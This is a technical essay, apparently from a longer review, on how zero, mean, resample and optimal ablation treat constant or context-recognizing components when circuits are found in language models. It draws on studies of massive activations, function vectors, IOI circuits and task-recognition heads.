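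People still disagree about whether massive activations are useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outlier reappeared inside that channel, which the paper treats as evidence that the outlier has a function. This doesn't contradict the rescaling result, since the two experiments changed different parts of the architecture.

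Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that massive activations make a model's output less sensitive to small disturbances. In their Shakespeare model, zeroing the top four cut the share of predictions that survived a deliberate disturbance from 59.38% to 1.95%. But the same change ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, so it's hard to conclude that the activations serve to make the model robust. Shi and colleagues found that some of the constancy may be a handicap. When they reduced it by masking parts of the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

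### An edge that carries only position

Nobody has a complete specification of what LLaMA2-7B computes, so what it uses is always open to some dispute. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling models from known programs. Miller and colleagues used one such model, X-Proportion, to examine a component that carries only positional information.

X-Proportion takes a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of the characters so far that are "x". For the string "xaxb" the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. It has two layers with one attention head each, and works like this:

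1. The input supplies two facts at each position: the character and the position number.
2. The MLP in the first layer marks every "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0.
3. The head in the second layer uses the position numbers to pick out every position up to the current one, and averages the marks there.
4. The average goes to the output.

The model doesn't use its other head or its other MLP.

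The head gets its position numbers through the direct edge from the input. That edge also carries the characters, but the head does not use them because the MLP has already supplied the marks.

Suppose we resample this edge, using the string "bbxa" as the reference. The character at the fourth position changes from "b" to "a", but the position number is still 4. The head uses only the number, so the output stays the same and the edge scores zero. Zero ablation removes the position numbers, which the head requires to compute the order of the characters, so the edge is necessary under this test.

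The vector on this edge changes from string to string, but the part that the head uses is always the same. Replacing the original vector with the reference vector therefore has no effect on the output. A researcher who saw that the two vectors differed might wrongly conclude that the edge was irrelevant or that another component was compensating for its loss.

This edge distorted a benchmark in which Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and a second compiled model, which reverses a string, to evaluate three search methods: ACDC, learned masks and a gradient-based score. They defined the correct circuit as the edges each model needs under zero ablation. All three methods use resample ablation or an approximation to it, so they could not detect that the position edge mattered, and the benchmark penalized them for leaving it out.

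When Miller and colleagues graded the methods again with a key that contained only the edges needed under resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The researchers had adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of whole components, but they compared the resulting circuits with both keys, so the choice of key explains the difference.

The new grading is fairer to the algorithms because it tests them on something they can detect. But it also counts a circuit as fully correct when the circuit is missing an edge the program uses. Rebuilding the model from only the listed edges, with the others left empty, would produce a program that couldn't tell earlier characters from later ones. Miller and colleagues accept this because they think the choice of ablation helps define the task.

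### A query that never changes

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a nearly constant component in a trained model and measured how constant it was. They trained small models on Python code with most weights held at zero, so that each part has only a few connections to trace.

One of their circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.

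At the end of the string, the head multiplies the query, a number from the current token, by the key at each earlier token. The larger the product, the more attention that earlier token gets. The query appeared to be the same positive number every time.

Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 50 other tokens. Their products are then 6 at the mark and 0 elsewhere. Softmax turns these into weights in the ratio e⁶ to 1, or about 403 to 1, so the opening mark gets 403/453, or about 89%, of the attention. If the query were 0, all the products would be 0 and the mark would get only 1/51, or about 2%. The head therefore needs the query to focus on the mark, even though the query carries no information about which mark opened the string.

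Gao and colleagues tested whether the query was constant by fixing it at a single value across all the pretraining data, not just on strings that needed closing. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 0.000026 nats per token. Zeroing the output that the query helps compute raised the loss by 0.000147 nats.

They conclude that treating the query as a constant is a valid simplification. I'd call it a good approximation, because fixing the query still hurts performance about 18% as much as zeroing the output, which suggests that the query's small variations matter on some inputs. The comparison also helps distinguish a constant component from an unused one. Fixing the query would do little harm in either case, but the greater harm from zeroing the output shows that the model uses what this head produces. Zeroing the query would have tested the model's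 dependence on it more directly.

Gao and colleagues search for circuits by replacing model components with their averages over the pretraining data. Such a search could remove a perfectly constant query from the circuit without changing the model's output. Their written account of the circuit still mentions the constant query, and the head's behaviour would be hard to understand if it didn't.

### Writing the constant down

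A constant like this is easy to include in a description of a circuit. Suppose a component always outputs c, and the next layer computes W(x + c) + b, where x is everything else in the stream. This equals Wx + (Wc + b), so we can delete the component and change the layer's bias to Wc + b without changing any output. If the layer isn't linear, we can't fold c into the bias this way, but we can still store it as a fixed value. We can also store one value per position for the position numbers in X-Proportion, and a key and value for an attention sink.

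Mean ablation automatically replaces each omitted component with its mean output, so a circuit that passes a faithfulness test consists of the listed components plus the constants the test supplied. If the published description lists only the components, a reader can't tell that the circuit also depends on those constants.

In LLaMA2-7B, a circuit found by mean ablation for almost any behaviour would leave out the four massive activations, yet zeroing them stops the model from predicting text at all. A better description would include their values, the early MLP layer that produces them, and the effect of setting them to zero. Readers could then predict that damage to that MLP layer could break the circuit, even though the circuit doesn't contain it.

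Replacing a component with its stored value is safe only on inputs where the component is constant. Massive activations are constant on nearly all text. The signal that a name comes next is constant on IOI prompts, but a fixed bias in its place would be wrong wherever the next word should be a verb.

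## Components that recognize the task or context

Many components vary across text in general but stay constant on the prompts for one task. Such a component might signal that the text is Python code, that the next word should be a name, or that the task is to give antonyms. A *context recognizer* is a component that signals which task, format or setting the input belongs to.

A massive activation is nearly the same on all text, so researchers can describe it as a fixed number. A context recognizer's output depends on the input, but it takes only one value across a dataset drawn from a single setting.

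Suppose a model reads a Python session and predicts what Python will print. If the session looks up a name that is missing from a dictionary, Python prints an error message beginning with "Traceback". Let d(x) be 1 if the last name in the text has not occurred before and 0 if it has. Let r(x) be 1 if the text is Python and 0 if it isn't. The model favours "Traceback" with strength

r(x) · d(x)

On Python prompts r is always 1, so the strength equals d(x). Mean ablation with Python reference data keeps r at 1, and the search returns a circuit that contains only d. This circuit predicts "Traceback" after a new name, which is correct on every prompt in the dataset. But it also predicts "Traceback" after the English text "Bob is twelve, Alice is fifteen, and Maria", because "Maria" is new there too. The model predicts an ordinary word, because r is 0.

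We also can't tell from the dataset what r responds to. It could be Python, interactive sessions, dictionaries, or nothing, in which case r would be a bias. In all four cases, r would have the same value on every prompt in the dataset.

### What the IOI prompts reveal and hide

In the IOI task, GPT-2 small has to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". Wang and colleagues took their reference values from ABC prompts, which repeat no name. On these prompts, the Duplicate Token Heads have no earlier occurrence to detect, so their output changes and the ablation has an effect that reveals them.

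Another of their experiments shows how much depends on the reference data. They replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, which both supply the position of the first "John", with values from two kinds of sentence:

- When the sentences changed that position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, which use this information.
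- When the sentences had a different repeated name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much.

Both cases used the same heads and metric. A researcher who used only the second kind of sentence could easily have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

Ablation with the ABC prompts still misses any components that determine that a name should come next, because these prompts end at the same point in the sentence as the IOI prompts.

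That decision is a large part of predicting "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49% and the wrong name typically about a thirty-fifth as much, which leaves about half of the probability for other words. The circuit explains why "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", but not why it gets a higher probability than a word like "the".

When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' input to the Name Mover Heads with values from ABC prompts, the Name Mover Heads paid less attention to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They were still attending to a name, so the ablation probably did not remove whatever directs them to names rather than to "store". That mechanism may be in the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout, or spread over many components.

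Heimersheim and Nanda list five ways to alter an IOI sentence, such as changing one name, swapping the names' positions or changing all three names. They recommend changing all three for "finding and confirming all relevant components". But all five ways change only the names, so none can expose a component that responds to the rest of the sentence.

Their prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden have the same gap, since both concern a political leader and both call for a country. A signal that the answer is a country is therefore constant across the two. Another of their pairs could expose this signal, because it should change between the two prompts. Both are about where the Colosseum is, but one stops just before the city and the other just before the country.

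Heimersheim and Nanda recommend that the final test of a hypothesised circuit use prompts that change every variable in it. This is good advice, but it doesn't help with a recognizer that nobody has thought of, because researchers have no reason to vary what it detects.

### "Is Python" features in Gemma 9B

Some researchers deliberately leave out context recognizers. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits made of features learned by sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept.

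The experiment used four autoencoders in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. For each task, a mask trained to match the full model's logit difference with few features kept or removed each feature at each token position. Removing a feature meant replacing its value with its average at that position over the task's prompts. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), choosing a singular or plural verb, and predicting the output of two kinds of Python code. One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

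In a discussion below the post, a reader asked what would happen with zero ablation. The reply was that mean ablation limits a circuit to "the things which change between examples in a task", so the code circuits don't need features for "is python", which are active on every example. With zero ablation, according to the reply, the circuit would have to include every feature that any part of the task requires.

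This is a sensible way to get a circuit small enough to read. The circuit for dictionary lookups was useful because it suggested that Gemma decides whether a key exists by checking whether the name has occurred before. The researchers then wrote a dictionary with the numbers as keys and the names as values, and looked up "Ethan". Python would report an error because "Ethan" is a value rather than a key. Gemma gave "Traceback" a probability of only 7.8% and gave 66.1% to "1", the first digit of an age.

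But the trick prompt was also Python, so the "is python" features presumably stayed on. The prompt's success supports the account of how Gemma checks for keys, but doesn't test whether the short list of features is enough to predict what Gemma does elsewhere.

Their check for missing features has the same limit. They drew five random sets of 14 features from a 55-feature verb circuit and mean-ablated each set in both the circuit and the full model. The two mostly lost similar amounts of performance, which suggested that the circuit wasn't missing anything large. But a constant feature outside the circuit has the same value in both runs, since its mean equals its normal value, so it can't create a difference between them, however important it is.

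Caples and colleagues note that these averages require prompts built from a template, so that each position always plays the same role. They expect to need zero ablation for text that doesn't follow a template. If so, circuits for these more realistic tasks would again include the components that recognize the task or context.

### Features that detect a task

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with zero ablation and did find recognizers. They studied in-context learning in Gemma-1 2B. In-context learning is when a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should answer "slow".

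Their circuits contain two families of features:

1. Task-detection features respond when an example completes the task, as "cold" does after "hot". About 97% of their total activation falls on the answers in the examples.
2. Task-execution features prepare the model to carry out the task. About 90% of their activation falls on the arrows, just before an answer is due.

When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the detection features for a task, the matching execution features became much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, including naming a person's profession.

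To test whether the circuits were specific to their tasks, they removed the most important features for one task until faithfulness fell to 0.3. This had little effect on most other tasks, except for some closely related ones, such as translation from different languages. These features therefore carry information about which task the prompt contains. A feature that detects antonyms should be active in every antonym prompt, so replacing it with its average over antonym prompts would preserve most of its effect.

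These circuits needed about 500 nodes to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6, where a node is one feature at one type of token. Recognizers may not explain the difference between this number and the fewer than 20 features in Gemma 9B, because the two projects also used different models, tasks, search methods and numbers of autoencoders. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated only in layers 11 and 12, about 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score, so the number of layers alone makes a large difference.

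*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that some features recur across different in-context tasks. Ablating the selected features together at the end of the prompt lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and architecture. The drop was always larger than the average drop from ablating the same number of other features with similar activity.

### The average as an instruction

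Evidence that a head's average output can carry a whole task goes back to Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They worked with prompts of the "hot → cold" kind and proceeded as follows:

1. For each attention head, they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for one task, such as antonyms.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
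3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this over many tasks, selected the heads with the largest effects, and added up those heads' averages for one task. This sum is the task's *function vector*.

They used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. They then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on new prompts with either shuffled examples or none. The table gives accuracy averaged over six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten proper examples.

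| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 0.3% of the time. With the antonym vector added, this rose to 67.7%.

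Each part of a function vector is a head's average output over one task's prompts, which is the value mean ablation would insert if the reference data came from the same task. Mean-ablating all ten heads on antonym prompts with such data would remove what varies from prompt to prompt but keep the signal to produce an antonym. The search could easily give these heads low scores, even though the average left in place is enough to make GPT-J perform the task more than half the time without any examples.

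Adding a vector can show that it is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally needs it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether models need the heads that carry function vectors by ablating them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked heads with Todd and colleagues' method on 26 tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 others while ablating between 1% and 20% of the heads. Ablating the function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and much more than ablating random heads did.

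Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation, but they averaged each head's output over their whole collection of tasks. An average over antonyms, translations, capital cities and many other tasks doesn't cause the model to do any particular one, so mean ablation can find these heads if the tasks in the reference data vary. They got similar results when they replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

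*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads that continue abstract patterns and finds that their outputs can be read as function vectors. This suggests that the model computes the instruction from the examples, a computation that a circuit with the instruction held fixed would omit.

### Which answers are possible, and which is right

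*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest to isolating recognition in attention heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue gave models eight labelled examples and a new text to classify, such as a film review to label "positive" or "negative". To answer, a model needs to know which labels are possible, which they call *task recognition*, and which of those labels fits the text, which they call *task learning*.

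The paper gives each head a recognition score and a learning score. The recognition score is the size of the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label words' vectors. The learning score measures how much that part raises the correct label's logit relative to the others. For example, a head that adds 3 to the logits of both "positive" and "negative" helps the model recognize the task but doesn't help it choose between the labels. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 1 from the other's does help it choose.

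They then removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B, and averaged the results over seven datasets:

- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy collapsed as well, since an answer outside the label set can't be correct.
- Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, while accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still chose from the right labels but chose badly.

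A standard circuit search could miss the recognition heads for two reasons. First, the possible labels are the same in every prompt from one dataset, so the part of a head's output that raises all of them is probably nearly constant. Replacing the output with its average over that dataset would preserve that part. Second, if the metric is the logit difference between "positive" and "negative", raising both logits equally doesn't change it. The search would tend to identify the learning heads as the circuit for classifying reviews, much as the IOI circuit explains the choice between two names.

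The recognition heads overlap considerably across datasets, while the learning heads vary widely. A search within a single task is therefore likely to overlook the heads that have a role in many tasks. The recognition heads don't recognize every possible set of labels, though. When Yang and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary labels such as "0" and "1", removing these heads had little effect.

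Two studies seem to disagree about the effect of removing induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Yang and colleagues found that removing these heads does nearly as much damage as removing recognition heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above a billion parameters, removing them does about as little damage as removing random heads, provided the top function-vector heads stay in place.

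Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Yin and Steinhardt identify induction heads by how they behave on repeated random tokens. Yang and colleagues identify them by how strongly they attend to the labels in the examples, which is also how a head would get information about the possible labels. Both sets of results are compatible with a small group of heads that encode the task and count as induction heads under some definitions.

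### Comparing a task with ordinary text

*Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over the reference data and its variation around that average.*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. We can go one step further and separate the task from text in general. Let g be the head's average over general text and t its average over the task's prompts. Then

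a(x) = g + (t − g) + (a(x) − t)

The first term is a bias. The second is what the head adds whenever the model is doing this task, so it contains the recognizer's signal. The third varies across prompts within the task. Mean ablation removes only the third term when the reference data is the task's own prompts, but also removes the second when the reference data is general text.

If a gate is 1 on task prompts and 0 elsewhere, then t is 1, and g is close to 0 because task prompts are a tiny share of all text. Almost all of the output is therefore in the second term.

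The second term can be large in practice. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) built a baseline for each head from general text. They averaged how strongly the head attends from each kind of token to each other kind, and what it copies when it attends. For a new prompt, they combined the averages for its tokens. The result is what the head would output if it treated every token in its usual way, regardless of order.

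They replaced every attention head in the model with this baseline and measured how much the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, increased.

| Prompts | Rise in loss, GPT-2 | Rise in loss, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples of a task, then a question | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| A repeated sequence of random tokens | 9.19 | 14.01 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.82 | 2.00 |

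The baseline did far more damage on prompts with examples than on ordinary text. Task recognition can't explain the whole difference, because the baseline also discards word order, which the model needs to match each answer to its question. Shuffling the tokens in these prompts raised GPT-2's loss by 5.86 without any ablation.

In a more task-specific experiment, Adler and colleagues averaged the difference between each head's real output and its baseline over the prompts for one task, which gives roughly the second term above. These averages worked as function vectors. Choosing heads by the size of this difference was about as accurate as choosing them by Todd and colleagues' method, and took only one forward pass.

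The reference data can also come from a related task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used average activations from standard addition to identify the heads responsible for off-by-one addition.

*Thinking Sparks!* also describes a pilot that mean-ablated matched groups of five heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from a mathematics competition. The effects often barely differed between groups. We'd expect this if much of the heads' contribution were in their averages, but a pilot on one small model can't rule out other explanations.

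### How many recognizers do published circuits omit?

Yang and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt, and Kharlapenko and colleagues show that models contain components that recognize tasks and that removing them does serious damage. A search that uses mean or resample ablation will miss such a component if its output is constant on the reference and evaluation data, because ablation then leaves that output unchanged. There seems to be no published count of the components missed this way, which would require taking a particular published circuit and listing the recognizers it leaves out.

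Li and Subramani have the closest design. They take the circuit for one task, ablate it while the model performs another, and compare zero ablation with mean ablation. For mean ablation, they use averages from altered prompts for the second task. This measures how much the components inside a circuit matter to other tasks. To count the components a circuit misses, a researcher would have to ablate those outside it, first with averages from the task's own prompts and then with averages from other text. Any component that scored near zero with the task averages and high with the others would be a candidate omission.

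For IOI in GPT-2 small, this would mean testing the 118 attention heads outside the circuit and all 12 MLP layers, which is a small job by current standards. The number of components found would still depend on which other text is used. Sentences that stop where a verb should come next could expose a signal that a name comes next, but exposing a signal that the text is English would require sentences in another language.

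## What zero ablation and optimal ablation reveal

In the earlier example with margin 4g, zero ablation revealed all 4 points that the constant gate g contributes, while mean and resample ablation with task prompts revealed none. Zero ablation therefore seems like the obvious remedy.

But zero ablation can also give a high score to a component that does nothing useful. Suppose a head always adds 5 to one number in the residual stream, and a later layer always subtracts 5 from it. The model would work equally well if both were removed, but zeroing only the head leaves the −5 in place, which may ruin the output.

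The underlying problem is that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson discuss one way to teach this, which is to set random outputs to zero during training (dropout) so that later layers learn to cope with missing inputs. But this produces a different model from the one under study, and probably a harder one to analyze, because dropout tends to make a model spread each computation over many components.

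### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information about the prompt that later layers need, or it can insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. False information may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may contradict the other components and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

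They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. The model normally gives the right label a probability of 1 for both inputs. Without the component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the model's normal output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output on the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

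Optimal ablation is meant to make a component's score reflect only the deletion of information. That goal is reasonable for a component that carries information about the prompt. But a constant component carries no information that distinguishes one prompt in the dataset from another, so there is nothing to delete. Setting the gate to 0 does harm because later layers respond as if the prompt were off-task when it isn't.

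Zero ablation exposes a constant component by damaging the model's performance, and under these definitions all of that damage counts as spoofing. A method designed to minimise spoofing will therefore also remove the evidence that the model uses the component.

### The constant that does least harm

Optimal ablation is such a method. It replaces a component's output with the constant a* that minimises the average of

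L(M(x, a), M(x))

over the evaluation data. As before, M(x, a) is the output with the component set to a. L measures how far this is from the normal output M(x), usually as a KL divergence. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less harm on average:

1. Let G(a) be the average loss over the evaluation data when the component is set to a on every prompt. By definition, no value of a gives a lower loss than G(a*).
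2. A method that ignores the prompt draws its replacement from some fixed distribution. Zero ablation always draws 0, mean ablation always draws the mean, and resample ablation draws the component's output on a random other prompt.
3. The method's loss is the average of G over these draws. Since none of the values is below G(a*), their average can't be either.

The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the prompt. Otherwise, a method could choose the best value for each prompt. A value taken from a paired counterfactual prompt isn't independent of the original prompt.

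Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is a squared distance and the output depends linearly on the component, with a strength that doesn't vary with the component's value. Later layers of a transformer are usually far from linear, so the mean and the best constant can differ widely.

### Optimal ablation on the IOI task

Li and Janson compared six ways of replacing each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. In the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with random distinct names.

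| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

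For the median component, replacing its output with the optimal constant raises the loss only about a ninth as much as replacing it with zero. Li and Janson conclude that false information accounts for most of the increase in loss under zero, mean and resample ablation. This follows from their definitions, because the optimal constant raises the loss less than these methods do without providing any more information about the prompt.

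For zero ablation, though, some of the excess comes from putting the model into a strange state, and some may come from removing a constant signal that the model relies on. We can't tell from the table how much each contributes.

The low correlation of 0.590 in the last column is similarly ambiguous. Li and Janson regard replacement from a paired counterfactual prompt as perhaps the best of the older measures, so a low correlation with it counts against zero ablation. But the paired measure can't detect the signal that a name comes next, so any method that does detect it would disagree with that measure. Zero ablation may rank components differently because it is noisy, because it detects constants, or both.

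The zero-ablation row also leaves out one constant. Every prompt in these experiments starts with the same padding token, and Li and Janson never replace outputs at that position, even under zero ablation. They regard it as part of the architecture. This is sensible for measuring information about the prompt, but the scores therefore can't measure how much the model depends on an attention sink at the first token.

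### Why optimal ablation can't expose a constant component

The earlier result that a constant component scores zero under optimal ablation holds even if the component is constant only on the evaluation data. Setting the component to its usual output c leaves the model's output on that data unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero, the lowest value it can take.

Better counterfactual prompts don't change the result of optimal ablation, because it doesn't take its replacement value from reference data. Suppose the gate g is 1 on IOI prompts and 0 on prompts that stop where a verb belongs. Mean ablation with the verb prompts sets g to 0 and measures its full effect of 4 points. The best constant for optimal ablation is still 1, so the gate scores zero.

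Optimal ablation is therefore the worst of these methods for finding constant components. It does no harm whenever some fixed replacement does none, even if other replacements do a lot. The same applies to a nearly constant component, because its score under optimal ablation can't exceed its score under mean ablation with the task's own prompts.

A researcher could instead measure loss against the correct answers. Setting the component to the constant c would leave this loss unchanged, and another constant might reduce it by making the model better at the task. The component's score would be zero or negative, so a search would still discard it. Li and Janson prefer to compare with the full model's output, partly because a circuit could otherwise outperform the full model by leaving out mechanisms that hurt performance on the task.

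Optimal ablation also gives a lower loss when a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit and trains all the replacement constants together. On IOI, Li and Janson found 1,000-edge circuits whose loss was 32% lower than with paired counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. They take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than people had thought.

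The constants themselves may account for some of the circuit's performance. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The function-vector experiments suggest more caution, since a single fixed vector was often enough to make GPT-J perform a task. Constants trained on IOI prompts could similarly prompt the model to output a name, and a list of the circuit's edges wouldn't show this.

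### One head in Gemma-2-2B

Zero and mean ablation can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same head. In May 2026, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream just after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and chose a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The test data were 2,000 sequences that contained a pair of tokens, A and B, and later repeated A.

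Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. The head therefore appears to drive the feature if we use only zero ablation, but not if we use only mean ablation.

The researcher attributed the gap to zero ablation taking the model off-distribution, into internal states that never occur in normal use. That is possible, but the feature reads the stream immediately after the head's layer. Only that layer's normalisation and MLP lie between the head and the feature, so a disturbance has less opportunity to grow than it would by the end of the model.

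The head might instead supply a constant signal that the feature depends on, or a signal that varies widely in ways the average doesn't reflect. Suppose the feature's activation averages 10, the head supplies 5.7 of this on average, and the contributions add up. Zeroing the head lowers the average to 4.3, a 57% cut. Mean ablation gives every sequence the same 5.7, so the average stays at 10.

This arithmetic is the same whether the head supplies 5.7 on every sequence or 11.4 on half of them and nothing on the rest. In the second case, the head has a large effect on individual sequences. An unchanged average under mean ablation therefore shows neither that the head is irrelevant nor that it is constant.

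A few further measurements would separate these explanations:

1. Record the head's output on each sequence and see how much it varies. Also average the absolute change in the feature under mean ablation, so that rises and falls don't cancel.
2. If the output is nearly constant, replace it with other vectors that are as far from its usual value as zero is. If these do as much damage as zero, the size of the disturbance could explain the result.
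3. Replace the output with values that the head produces on ordinary text without repetition. The head really does produce these values, so this is a fairer test of whether the feature needs the usual signal.

The last measurement also helps with the head whose +5 cancels a later −5. If the head outputs 5 on all text, replacing its output with values from other text won't disturb the balance, though replacing it with zero will. A useful bias that is constant everywhere would give the same result, so distinguishing the two would require removing the head and the later −5 together. The Gemma experiment covered one layer of one model and didn't include resample ablation, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

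### Size-matched controls

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) develops a control much like the second measurement. The paper uses image classifiers and mean ablation, but the method also applies to language models and zero ablation.

Replacing an output x with its mean x̄ adds the vector x̄ − x to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia ran the model again with the entries of this vector shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same norm and is added at the same place, but its direction no longer matches what the component computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, then the real ablation's damage doesn't show that the component's content matters.

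In the model MambaVision-T, mean-ablating the block that appeared most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. Using shuffled vectors at the same place lowered it by about 1.3 points on average. A ranking based on ablation alone would have put this block first, mainly because the model is sensitive to changes at that position.

The control doesn't always cancel the effect. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real and shuffled ablations did significantly different amounts of damage in seven of the 12 layers. The real ablation did more damage in five of them, by up to 4.2 points.

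Mean ablation with the task's own data adds x̄ − x, which is zero for a constant component, so there is nothing to shuffle. Zero ablation adds −c, where c is the component's constant output. For example, if c = (3, 0, 0, 1), zero ablation adds (−3, 0, 0, −1) and leaves the zero vector. One shuffled version adds (0, −3, −1, 0), which gives (3, −3, −1, 1). This keeps the original 3 and 1 but adds a disturbance as large as the one from zeroing. If zeroing does much more harm than many such shuffles, the model probably needs the signal itself.

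This control has several limits:

- It matches the size of the disturbance but not its direction. Kousar and Zia point out that a direction to which later layers are especially sensitive will look like meaningful content. The head whose +5 cancels a later −5 could therefore pass the test.
- Shuffling can be harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffled vectors cost 10.1 points of accuracy and the real ablation only 1.4. As a check, Kousar and Zia also kept each number in place and flipped the signs of about half of them. Neither version is gentle with a massive activation. Shuffling moves a huge value into a place that normally holds a tiny one, while sign flipping under zero ablation sets it either to zero or to twice its usual value.
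- A single shuffle can mislead. Three blocks of MambaVision-B seemed to have meaningful effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but these fell to between 0.00 and 0.09 with ten.
- An unsuitable replacement value can hide a real effect. With larger images, the average difference between real and shuffled damage was 0.23 points when the means came from images of that size, and about zero when they came from smaller images. Zero may be an even less suitable value, so equal damage under zero ablation doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal.

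Kousar and Zia suggest that circuit searches such as ACDC should compare each ablation with a size-matched control before discarding a component. This could remove components that only appear important, but it can't restore a constant component if the search uses mean ablation, because the ablation and the control both score zero.

### Circuits that tasks share

As their control, Li and Subramani instead ablate a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP layers. Late in OLMo-2-1B's training, zeroing the circuit for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects cut accuracy from about 95% to 0%, while zeroing a random set cut it to 30%. On science exam questions, both left accuracy near 25%, so zeroing the circuit did no more harm than zeroing a random set.

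This comparison shows that not every set of that many components would do the same damage when removed. It doesn't control for the size of the disturbance, since the components in a circuit may have larger outputs than those in a random set. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their search may favour components with large activations. They take the extra damage from ablating these components as evidence that the components matter, but zeroing larger outputs would tend to do more damage anyway.

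The main finding is that circuits made of heads and MLP layers are mostly not specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the addition circuit cut addition accuracy by 99%, and zeroing the circuits for the other tasks also cut it by an average of 99%.

Li and Subramani then repeated the tests with mean ablation on six tasks and five models. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit, but on average by only 0.7 points under zero ablation and 1.6 points under mean ablation. For circuits made of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 36.1 points.

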